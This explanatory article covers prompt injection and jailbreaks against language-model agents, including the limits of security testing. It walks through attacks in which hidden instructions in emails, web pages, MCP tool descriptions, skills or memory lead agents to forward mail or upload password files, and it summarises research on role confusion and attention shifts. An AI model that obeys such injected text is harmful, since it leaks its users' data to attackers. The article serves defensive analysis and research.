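# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the limits of security testing for language-model agents

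## What the attacks are and how software is normally tested

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both work through ordinary text. In a jailbreak, a user words an input so that the model does something its safety training or safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the model follows untrusted text, such as the body of an email or the contents of a web page, as an instruction when it should only have treated it as material to work on. When either attack succeeds against a chatbot, the chatbot produces text it should not. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. A successful attack on an agent can do more harm because the agent can send the wrong email or delete the wrong file.

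OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software risks, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections. The survey also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one for every 100,000 addresses.

### An email assistant, step by step

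Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models, gives a simple example in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. A company offers an assistant that can read and send a user's email. In a slightly changed version, the user asks it to summarise today's mail and forward anything about operations to a colleague.

The model receives this request as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They become part of its context window, the single sequence of tokens that contains all the input the model works from. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the window must fit the developer's instructions, every message, every tool result and document, and the descriptions of the tools. Claude Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

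The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as to manage a mailbox, be brief, and send mail only when the user asks. The user message is the request that the user types.

1. The application joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user message into one sequence and runs the model on it.
2. The model generates a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. This first one asks for today's mail. The model cannot open a mailbox itself; ordinary code in the application reads the call, fetches the mail and appends it to the sequence as a new message.
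3. The application runs the model again on the longer sequence, which now contains, say, nine emails from nine different senders. The model generates another tool call, this time to forward the fourth email to the colleague.
4. The application forwards the email, appends a confirmation, and runs the model once more. The loop ends when the model generates a closing message for the user, in this case the summary.

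Suppose that one of the nine senders is an attacker whose email contains an instruction to forward the day's mail to an outside address. If the model generates the call to forward the mail, the application carries it out, because the call has the same form as a legitimate one. Schulhoff adds that the assistant may also do what the user asked, so that nothing appears to have gone wrong.

The email should have no authority to do this under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave. The document ranks the sources of instructions. Fixed root rules come first, followed by messages from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, in that order, and then default guidelines that can be overridden. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, but most writers also call the developer's instructions the system prompt.) Tool outputs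 and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates it to them. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but it writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and no code enforces the ranking in a plain agent loop.

### Who attacks, and who is harmed

Damianakis and Psounis divide the context into three parts: the system prompt *s*, the user message *u* and the data *d*, which covers retrieved documents, tool outputs and anything else the model takes in. In direct prompt injection the attacker's text goes into *u*, and in indirect prompt injection it goes into *d*, which includes the nine emails.

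In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the victim is usually the business that built the application. For example, a customer might talk a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor or revealing a confidential system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the agent will read. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the user is the victim in many such cases. The user of the email assistant, for example, lost a day's mail without doing anything wrong.

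In a jailbreak, the attacker is again the user, and the target is the model's safety training. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on making models write vulnerable code, remarks that the victim is unclear in many jailbreaks. A user who extracts instructions for a weapon may harm strangers months later, but extracting a rude poem for a screenshot does little harm to anyone except the vendor.

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Schulhoff defines jailbreaking as tricking a model with no developer instructions, and prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something other than the job a developer gave it. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), Schulhoff describes having thought of jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until a public exchange among several of the people who first described these attacks.

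*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks by threat model, meaning the assumptions about who the attacker is and what the attacker controls. Under its definitions, a prompt injection comes from a third party and a jailbreak comes from the user, which it calls "fundamentally different problems". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses another criterion, the attacker's objective, though it also keeps direct injection by users as a category.

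These schemes classify the support bot that recommends a competitor differently. Schulhoff would call it an injection, and so would Damianakis and Psounis, who hold that the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. Under the scheme of Kurakin and colleagues, it is not an injection because no third party is involved, and it is hardly a jailbreak either because the bot broke only a shop's rule. The hostile email is a prompt injection under all of these definitions. The definitions matter most when somebody quotes a success rate for "prompt injection" without saying which kind.

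### How prompt injection got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked it to translate into French a line containing an instruction to ignore the directions and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security exploit. He proposed the name "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs an attacker's input as part of a command.

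The security company Preamble had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding it in tasks where GPT-3 sorted texts into categories. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) made the report public that September. On 13 May, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) now credits that post with coining the term.

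The first public target was a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any tweet that mentioned remote work. Within days, people had got it to disclose its instructions (to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work) and to make threats against the president. They didn't need to know how to program, and they could read one another's attempts in the replies and adapt them.

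In these cases the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They tested Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The other routes they listed were pages planted for a search engine to retrieve, emails, pictures, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into a chat. One of their scenarios was the email assistant in the example, which reads and sends mail and has access to personal data.

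### The ordinary toolbox

Security testing developed around programs that people write line by line. For example, a mail program with no language model might store the name of each attachment in a space meant for 255 characters, without checking the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft one that makes the computer run their code. This flaw is a vulnerability, a mistake in design or code that lets somebody break a security rule. The patch is a line or two of code that rejects names over the limit. Programmers usually also add a regression test, a small automated check that gives the program a 300-character name after every later change and alerts them if the flaw has returned.

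In a penetration test, hired specialists look for flaws by attacking the running system for an agreed period, then report how they got in. The result depends a good deal on who they are and how long they had. Fuzzing automates the search. A program generates malformed inputs, often thousands a second, feeds them to the target and checks for crashes, so no person has to judge whether something went wrong.

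Many fuzzers also track which parts of the target each input reaches, and they keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the points where it branches between two paths, that the tests have run. Low coverage means that some of the code is untested. Even full coverage doesn't prove that the code is free of faults, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. In the mail program, for example, any attachment with a short name causes the faulty line to run but does no harm.

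So testers also divide the possible inputs into classes whose members the program treats alike. They don't need to try all of the more than 10^600 possible names of 255 one-byte characters, because the patched program only checks whether the name is over the limit. A name of 40 characters takes the same path as a name of 41. A tester picks one or two names from each class, plus names at the border, with lengths of 255 and 256. The classes come from the code or its specification. A tester can get them wrong, for instance by overlooking that the program treats names with a slash differently, but a closer reading of the code can correct the mistake.

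All of these methods still apply to much of the email assistant, including the function that sends mail, the check on who may log in, and the loop itself. They are less useful for testing the model. One harmless email may be enough to run every line of a simple agent loop, so code coverage can reach 100% before the tester has tried an attack. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and it has no line of code that compares a sender's authority with the user's, so a tester cannot find the classes of input by reading the model.

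Fixes are different too. The developer can train the model further, reword the system prompt, or add a filter, a separate classifier that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as hostile. The developer then has to measure how the change affects the system's response to inputs that nobody has tried. Regression tests can still catch the return of a known attack. But Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, warned that developers effectively start again on mitigations after every model upgrade, because the new version may interpret the same prompt differently.

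### Attack success rate

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may ignore the instructions in a hostile email on one run and follow them on the next. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. This rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had.

It also depends on what counts as the goal. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker's text sits in the result of the last tool call. The attacker's goal is to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the task in its next turn, such as one that logs a patient's vital signs. Each attempt consists of that one turn. It scores 0 if the agent does not call the tool and 0.4 if it does, with the other 0.6 spread over the arguments, and only a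 score above 0.99 counts as a success. The team deliberately chose harmless goals because a model may be vulnerable to injection and still refuse an obviously criminal action, which a test with criminal goals would record as resistance to injection.

Jailbreak tests need a baseline because some models answer dangerous questions when asked plainly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) runs each hazardous request twice, once in plain form and once transformed by an attack technique, and measures how much the model's safety behaviour worsens.

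An attack's success rate also depends on the denominator. Damianakis and Psounis collected the entries to two public attack competitions and found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The share of defences broken by at least one submission can be far higher. Kurakin and colleagues count by scenario, so they record a success for the attacker even if many attempts fail before one gets through.

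Success within *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. If each try in every scenario had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would succeed in about 32% of scenarios with ten tries and about 98% with a hundred.

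That result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose instead that attacks succeed every time in 3.77% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for a single try is the same, but repeating an attack gains the attacker nothing. Real systems presumably lie somewhere in between, and only a test that repeats its attacks can show where. This matters in practice for the email assistant, because an attacker can easily send another email tomorrow.

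Both calculations assume that the attacker keeps sending the same text. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as the highest probability of success that any text the attacker could write would have. A test measures the probability of success only for the texts the testers tried, so, apart from sampling error, its result is a lower bound on the best attack's success rate. The gap can be large. Kurakin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which attacks adapted to each target raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%.

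## The argument that there are too many edge cases to test

Many security researchers doubt that any amount of testing could show that a language model is safe from attack. They say that a model has too many edge cases, which are unusual inputs that its designers did not plan for. The argument has four premises, and some could be true while others are false.

1. Size: a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all.
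2. Boundary: nothing inside the model enforces a separation between data and instructions.
3. Repair: fixing one failure does not fix other failures like it.
4. One success: the attacker needs only one input that works, while the defender has to stop them all.

Schulhoff argues from the premises of size, repair and one success, as Willison did in September 2022, four days after naming prompt injection. Willison wrote that however many automated tests he ran, he could never be certain that a user wouldn't find some wording he hadn't predicted. The boundary premise is central to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, combines the size, boundary and repair premises.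 It argues that an "endless array" of attacks remains to be discovered, that vendors can block particular techniques but not the whole array, and that trusted commands and untrusted inputs reach the model through the same channel.

### Counting the inputs

Each position in a context window can hold any token in the model's vocabulary. With about 100,000 possible tokens and 200,000 positions, the number of inputs that fill the window is

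100,000^200,000 = (10^5)^200,000 = 10^1,000,000.

Schulhoff gives the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 as a one followed by a million zeros. For comparison, the universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Schulhoff assumes that a prompt takes a tenth of a second to test and that the tester can run a hundred at once, or a thousand prompts a second. At that rate, trying every sequence of four tokens would take about three billion years. Every sequence of five would take about 300 trillion years, roughly 20,000 times the age of the universe. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical even for prompts about as long as "Summarise today's mail". By this count, a filter that catches 99% of attacks would still miss 10^999,998 of the 10^1,000,000 possible ones.

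The arithmetic is right, but the number of possible sequences is a poor measure of security. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and the attacker can't try them all either. Security depends on how common successful attacks are among the texts that an attacker would think of writing or a search program would reach. At the 2% success rate of the competition entries that Damianakis and Psounis collected, an attacker would need around fifty tries, and shrinking the context window to a tenth of its size wouldn't change that.

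In a related objection, a reader commented under Schulhoff's post that the same count applies to social engineering (talking a person into breaking the rules), because a con artist also has an astronomical number of sentences to choose from. The reader added that people catch on after perhaps three failed attempts, but they don't always. The essay on Schneier's website describes a caller who posed as a police officer in the 1990s and 2000s and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees, but nobody explains such cases by the number of possible phone calls.

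### How ordinary software copes with the same numbers

Every modern processor adds pairs of 64-bit integers billions of times a second. There are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so a machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point more than fifty years ago. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he calculated that an exhaustive test of a single multiplier would take more than 10,000 years. In *Structured programming*, he wrote that a program has so many inputs that "demonstration of correctness by sampling is completely out of the question". In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, he argued that confidence in a program has to come from its internal structure, so programmers should look for structures that make that confidence possible.

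A simple 64-bit adder circuit adds two numbers the way people do on paper, one column at a time from the right. Each column takes one bit from each number and a carry from the previous column, so it has only eight possible inputs. Suppose an engineer checks all eight and finds that the column always produces the right digit and carry. Then the answer is right after one column, therefore after two, and so on up to 64, so eight checks and this short proof cover all 2^128 pairs of numbers.

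Larger programs need longer proofs, which a computer can check. A programmer's blog, kirancodes.me, gives the example of a theorem about a compression library, which states that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers about 10^2,600,000,000 possible files, a number with about 2,600 times as many zeros as Schulhoff's.

The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a formal specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can subvert the kernel by passing it malicious arguments or overflowing a buffer. They had to prove over 150 invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does,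 such as that two objects in memory never overlap. The work took about 20 person-years. Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. But people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code the kernel relies on, and in assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

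Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software, but AI is reducing that work. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A typical proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

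These proofs also have a limit that matters for language models. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) note that fuzzing tries a finite number of inputs and catches only visible failures such as crashes. A proof covers every input, but only for the property that an engineer has written down. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for their verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) find that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part is now choosing what to prove.

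The model's calculations are ordinary arithmetic, so a mathematician could in principle prove theorems about them, but it is hard to say what property to prove for the email assistant. "The contents of an email must not affect what the assistant does" won't work as a specification, because the user asked it to forward anything about operations, and it has to read the emails to know which ones to forward. "It must not obey instructions in emails" is closer to what the user wants, but nobody knows how to write a formal definition of obeying that a proof checker could use.

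So the number of inputs proves little by itself. The size premise supports the argument only if testers can't group a model's inputs into classes the way they do for an adder or a kernel, and the boundary premise gives a reason why they can't.

### SQL injection and the confused deputy

David C wrote the NCSC post for security professionals, many of whom treat prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection. He thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads them to expect the same kind of fix.

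Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by taking the text a visitor types and pasting it into a command such as "select every person whose name is '...'". The quotation marks around the name mark where it begins and ends. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, the database treats that quotation mark as the end of the name and reads the rest as part of the command, so it returns every customer's record.

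A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The placeholder can hold only a value, so the structure of the command is fixed before the database uses the name. The database searches for the attacker's text as a name and finds no match. The programmer doesn't need to list or recognise hostile names, because no name of any length can become a command.

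David C describes this as solving the problem "at its root" and gives other examples. The overlong attachment name that overwrites a mail program's memory is also data that the computer ends up running as instructions. Some ARM processors now tag memory by its purpose and enforce the separation in hardware. These fixes all work because the computer handles data and instructions differently somewhere, so engineers can put a barrier there.

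A language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next token in the same way whether the earlier ones came from the developer, the user or a stranger. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The recruiter's request and the hidden instruction both affect the prediction. Developers can put markers around the CV, train the model to give it less weight, or try to detect hostile passages. David C thinks these measures are worth having, but says they lay the ideas of data and instruction over a technology "that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

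He therefore suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Suppose a compiler on a shared computer keeps its billing records in a file that users may not access, but lets users choose where to save its output. A user who chooses the billing file can make the compiler overwrite it, because the operating system lets the compiler write to that file. Programmers can fix the flaw by having the compiler save output with the user's permissions instead of its own, so that the operating system blocks the write.

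In the email assistant, the model is the deputy because it is allowed to send mail from the user's account and the attacker is not. To copy the compiler's fix, the application would have to identify whose request each tool call serves. But the model produces the call from the whole context window, including the user's message and all nine emails, and the call doesn't record which of them led to it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and to use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do when it does. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

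The post slightly overstates the decline of SQL injection. It says that attacks peaked around 2010 and that, after a decade of breaches, they are now rare in websites. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Yet the security organisation MITRE ranked SQL injection second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In March 2024, two US agencies complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw after two decades of warnings. A complete fix exists, but not all programmers use it. Those who do can close a given hole permanently, while the developer of an email assistant has no equivalent fix for prompt injection.

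David C also varies in how strongly he puts the conclusion. He argues at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated", and at another that there is "a good chance" it never will be properly mitigated. The essay on Schneier's website likewise calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", then says in the next paragraph that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune. The weaker versions are easier to defend. Without a built-in boundary, nobody can point to a mechanism that guarantees a model will keep instructions and data separate, but experiments are needed to find out how often a well-trained model will confuse them.

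### Patching a bug and patching a brain

Schulhoff's best-known line is that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". Schulhoff writes that you can be 99.99% sure a bug in ordinary code is gone after you fix it, and 99.99% sure a bug in a model remains after you try to fix it. These figures express confidence and were not measured. Schulhoff's example is Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Researchers reported a prompt injection and Perplexity announced a patch, but the problem remained. It also remained after a second report and patch.

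Willison's 2022 post quotes the programmer known as glyph, who explains that older injection attacks exploit mistakes in syntax, so programmers can stop them by correcting the syntax. Plain English has no formal syntax to correct, and if a developer blocks one phrase, the attacker can use another. David C similarly distrusts lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a hostile request in infinitely many ways.

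The contrast with ordinary bugs is weaker than the slogan suggests, since fixing one bug does not rule out similar ones. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, fixed two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws set off emergency patching around the world (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*). Calif's *php2shell* (2026) credits the discovery to OpenAI and two security companies, Calif and Wiz. It also mentions a flaw from 2004 that attackers could likewise exploit when PHP ran out of memory. That flaw was fixed, but a similar one turned up 22 years later. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation had found one of the two new flaws in 2024, but work on a fix stalled for months.

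Bergmann (2026) reports in *The wrong crash* that PHP had more than 20,000 test files, a fuzzer and automatic memory checks, and that all of them missed these flaws. One flaw leaves a stale pointer, which is the address of memory that PHP has already released. The pointer does no harm until a later request uses it, but the fuzzer ran only one request at a time. The memory checks used debugging versions of PHP, which shut down differently from the version on a live server.

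Bergmann's next step is the best evidence for Schulhoff's contrast. He wrote a rule to exclude these dangerous pointers. When a request ends, no memory that survives it may contain an address inside the memory PHP has just released. He then built a tool that checks every surviving word of memory against the rule. He first tried it on versions of PHP with and without the known flaws, and it told them apart. Two weeks after the emergency release, a test run crashed in an unexpected place, and the tool identified the variable at fault. The crash came from a new flaw in the code that stores time zones, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The PHP project released the fix on 19 November.

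A patch in ordinary software can leave related flaws in place, but engineers can sometimes define the whole family of flaws in one sentence and have a program look for the rest. Bergmann could do this because he knew exactly what PHP's memory should look like at a particular moment. An equivalent rule for the email assistant might be that no tool call may carry out a stranger's instruction, but nobody knows which of the model's billions of numbers to inspect to check it.

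Some ordinary bugs are more like prompt injection. In a logic bug, a program keeps running but breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, for instance by showing one customer another customer's invoice. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A successful prompt injection is similar, because the agent sends the email and no error appears. But once somebody finds the invoice bug, a programmer can usually add an ownership check that works for every invoice.

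Changes to ordinary software also have effects that engineers can trace. When Klein and colleagues added a new kind of permission to seL4, they changed less than 5% of the code but spent about a person-year proving the kernel correct again. The failed proofs showed them which properties the change had broken. A developer who trains a model further can only find out what changed by testing it. The claim that there are too many edge cases to test doesn't settle how far such training protects against attacks it did not include, which is an empirical question.

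### One success is enough

Willison wrote that if a defence against SQL injection worked in 99% of cases, it would only be a matter of time before somebody found a way through. This is as true of ordinary software as it is of language models. The attacker who found one of PHP's two flaws did not need the other. But a parameterised query reduces the number of working injections at that point in the program to zero, so an attacker gains nothing by continuing to try there. With a model, the best that anyone has achieved is a low rate of successful attacks, so an attacker who keeps trying can still get through.

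How useful it is to block only some attacks depends on whether failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack against the real system, so developers who log tool calls and investigate the ones that fail may catch it early. The reader's point about con artists was similar, but relied on the victim becoming suspicious rather than on a monitoring system. Monitoring is less useful against an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the model. Schulhoff doubts that filters deter people, because entrants in live competitions kept trying until they got past them, even when it took a bit longer. But those entrants had come to break in, and none risked being locked out or arrested.

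The premise also depends on one successful attack doing serious damage. An attack that makes the assistant forward a day's mail to a stranger would do that, but if the assistant can only write summaries, the attack can only make it write a misleading one.

### What evidence would decide each premise

The number of possible inputs is undisputed, but it is an open question whether attacks fall into classes, so that testing a few from each class gives evidence about the rest. Researchers could investigate this by giving a team some kinds of attack to test and holding others back. The argument that there are too many edge cases to test would be much weaker if the team's results predicted how the model handled the kinds held back, and would look sound if they predicted none of them.

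The strongest evidence against the boundary premise would be a model that keeps data and instructions apart by design, remains useful for work such as sorting mail, and has either a proof of that separation or a long record of withstanding attacks. Willison hoped in 2022 that vendors would offer something like this, backed by formal research. The premise gains support each time a company trains a model to keep the two apart and determined attackers still get through. Apostol Vassilev's theorem that no fixed set of safeguards is complete also supports the premise, though it doesn't give a failure rate.

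Schulhoff's premise that a model can't be patched is the easiest to test. After a developer fixes one successful attack, testers try variants of it that are reworded, translated into another language, or moved to a different task. If the variants still work as often as before, Schulhoff is right. If they mostly fail, and keep failing after the next model upgrade, then a model can be patched, at least in part.

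Evidence on the premise that one success is enough must come from working systems as well as from models. It would include how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices, how much money or effort each attempt takes, and what the agent can do for the attacker once an attempt succeeds. A test that reports only the share of attacks that succeeded measures none of these.

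## How text in retrieved content and tool outputs takes control of an agent

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text where an agent is likely to read it, without needing access to the agent itself.

### One injection, step by step

Suppose a programmer uses an agent that can fetch web pages and run commands on the programmer's computer, which holds a file of passwords. The programmer asks the agent to summarize a web page, part of which an attacker wrote.

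1. The attacker's text tells the reader to upload the password file to the attacker's server. Human visitors may never notice it, because a web page can contain text in a one-pixel font or in the same colour as the background.
2. The agent fetches the page. Some agents also start work by themselves, for example when an email arrives, so an attack may not need any input from the user, as Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.
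3. The application adds the page's text to the context window, between markers that label it as the output of a tool.
4. If the attack works, the model responds to the attacker's text as it would to a request from the user, and generates a command that uploads the file.
5. The application runs the command with the programmer's permissions.
6. The model then generates the summary, which may be all that the programmer sees.

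Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, ran 100 attacks of this kind against OpenAI models from 2025. When the page contained a fake user command, most of the models uploaded the file in 0–2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, did so in 26%. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% for every model. The command was the same in both cases, so the outcome at step 4 depended heavily on the wording around it.

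### Where the text comes in

Anything an agent reads can contain a prompt injection, but channels differ in who can write to them and how much authority their text has.

Anyone can publish a web page, and although attackers can't choose who reads it, they can write about something their intended victims will look up. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. PromptArmor used a web page that looked like a guide to connecting two pieces of software but contained instructions in a one-pixel font. The agent followed them, collecting passwords and code from the user's project and sending them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

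An attacker can target a particular person by sending them an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail and the web. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data included in it. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the visit might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after a report in June. Attackers can use calendar invitations in a similar way. Ye and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which an invitation let attackers locate a person, steal data and turn on a boiler.

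Documents are harder to trace to a sender because people forward them and save them in shared folders. An agent may read a PDF long after everyone has forgotten where it came from.

Many code repositories accept comments and proposed changes from strangers, and coding agents often have permission to run commands. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA demonstrated an attack that ran the attacker's code on developers' machines by planting text where coding agents would find it. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a demonstration by Tenet Security with the same result.

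Tool descriptions have more authority than retrieved content or tool outputs because the application normally puts them next to the developer's own instructions. An agent's tools often come from outside companies through MCP, a common standard for connecting them, and each comes with a written description of how to use it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. For the attack to work, the user only had to install the tool and ask for a sum.

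Skills raise the same problem. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with small programs attached, that a user installs so an agent can do a particular job. *APEX* (2026), a paper on defending agents, lists skills and MCP servers among the new carriers of injections. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs does little to help, because the model has to follow a skill's instructions for the skill to be useful.

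Some agents also save notes for later sessions. If an injection gets the agent to save a false note, the attack can continue after the original web page is gone. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) includes memory and messages from other agents in the data that may contain an injection.

### What happens inside the model

Ye and colleagues looked for the cause of step 4 in the model's internal calculations. Markers in the context window give each stretch of text a role, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. A well-built application doesn't let an attacker insert real markers, but the attacker can still imitate a user's writing style. The researchers asked whether the marker or the style has more effect on how the model represents the text.

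Researchers wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles, one role at a time. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes for each token to predict which role's markers surround it. The words were the same for every role, so the probe could learn only the differences that the markers made.

Next, they labelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. In the four open models they examined, the probe instead gave an average probability of 76–88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output.

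To connect this to attacks, the researchers wrote 212 different wrappers around one command to upload a file. Some wrappers labeled the text as coming from the user, and others imitated a chat format. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% in the group where it rated the command most like user text. The probe produces this rating before the model generates any tokens.

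This correlation doesn't prove that the confusion causes the failure, because a wrapper might also make a command more persuasive in other ways. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. It used the attack with imitated reasoning, this time to get answers to harmful requests. When a second model rewrote the fake reasoning so that the argument stayed the same but the style no longer resembled the target's, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing plausible arguments with absurd ones hardly changed the rate (60% against 63%), so the attack's success depended mostly on the style of the text.

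Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that they don't keep track of where text came from. The second claim has better support than the first, because the probes show how a model represents text but not why the plain fake commands mostly failed. The team used the probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and leaves larger models for later work.

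An older study examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain heads normally give a lot of weight to the original instruction, but that during an injection the weight moves to the injected one. They measured this with a focus score:

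focus score = (1/|H|) × Σ_{h in H} Σ_{i in I} α_{h,i}

Here H is the set of heads that show the effect, I is the set of tokens in the original instruction, and α_{h,i} is the weight that head h gives to token i just before the model generates its first token of output. A low score suggests an injection. Finding the heads took only 30 random sentences and one very simple attack, and the same heads showed the effect on other attacks and datasets. Attacks that succeeded more often reduced attention to the original instruction more.

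The shift in attention may be a sign that the model is following the injected instruction rather than the reason it does so. Hung and colleagues tested five open models with at most nine billion parameters, on short tasks with a single instruction. Almost two years later, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) described its own test of the method as the first in a realistic agent setting.

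Damianakis and Psounis fit both findings into a simplified account in which a model attributes text to a source, recognises it as an instruction, ranks it against other instructions, and decides whether to comply. Role confusion affects attribution, and the attention shift affects ranking. They present the account as a useful abstraction and don't claim that a model carries out the steps in that order.

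Together, the two studies support David C's claim that a language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions. Models do have markers to distinguish the two, but in the models that Ye and colleagues probed, an attacker's wording could outweigh them. The results don't rule out a future model in which the markers outweigh the wording, and Ye and colleagues list how to build one as an open question.

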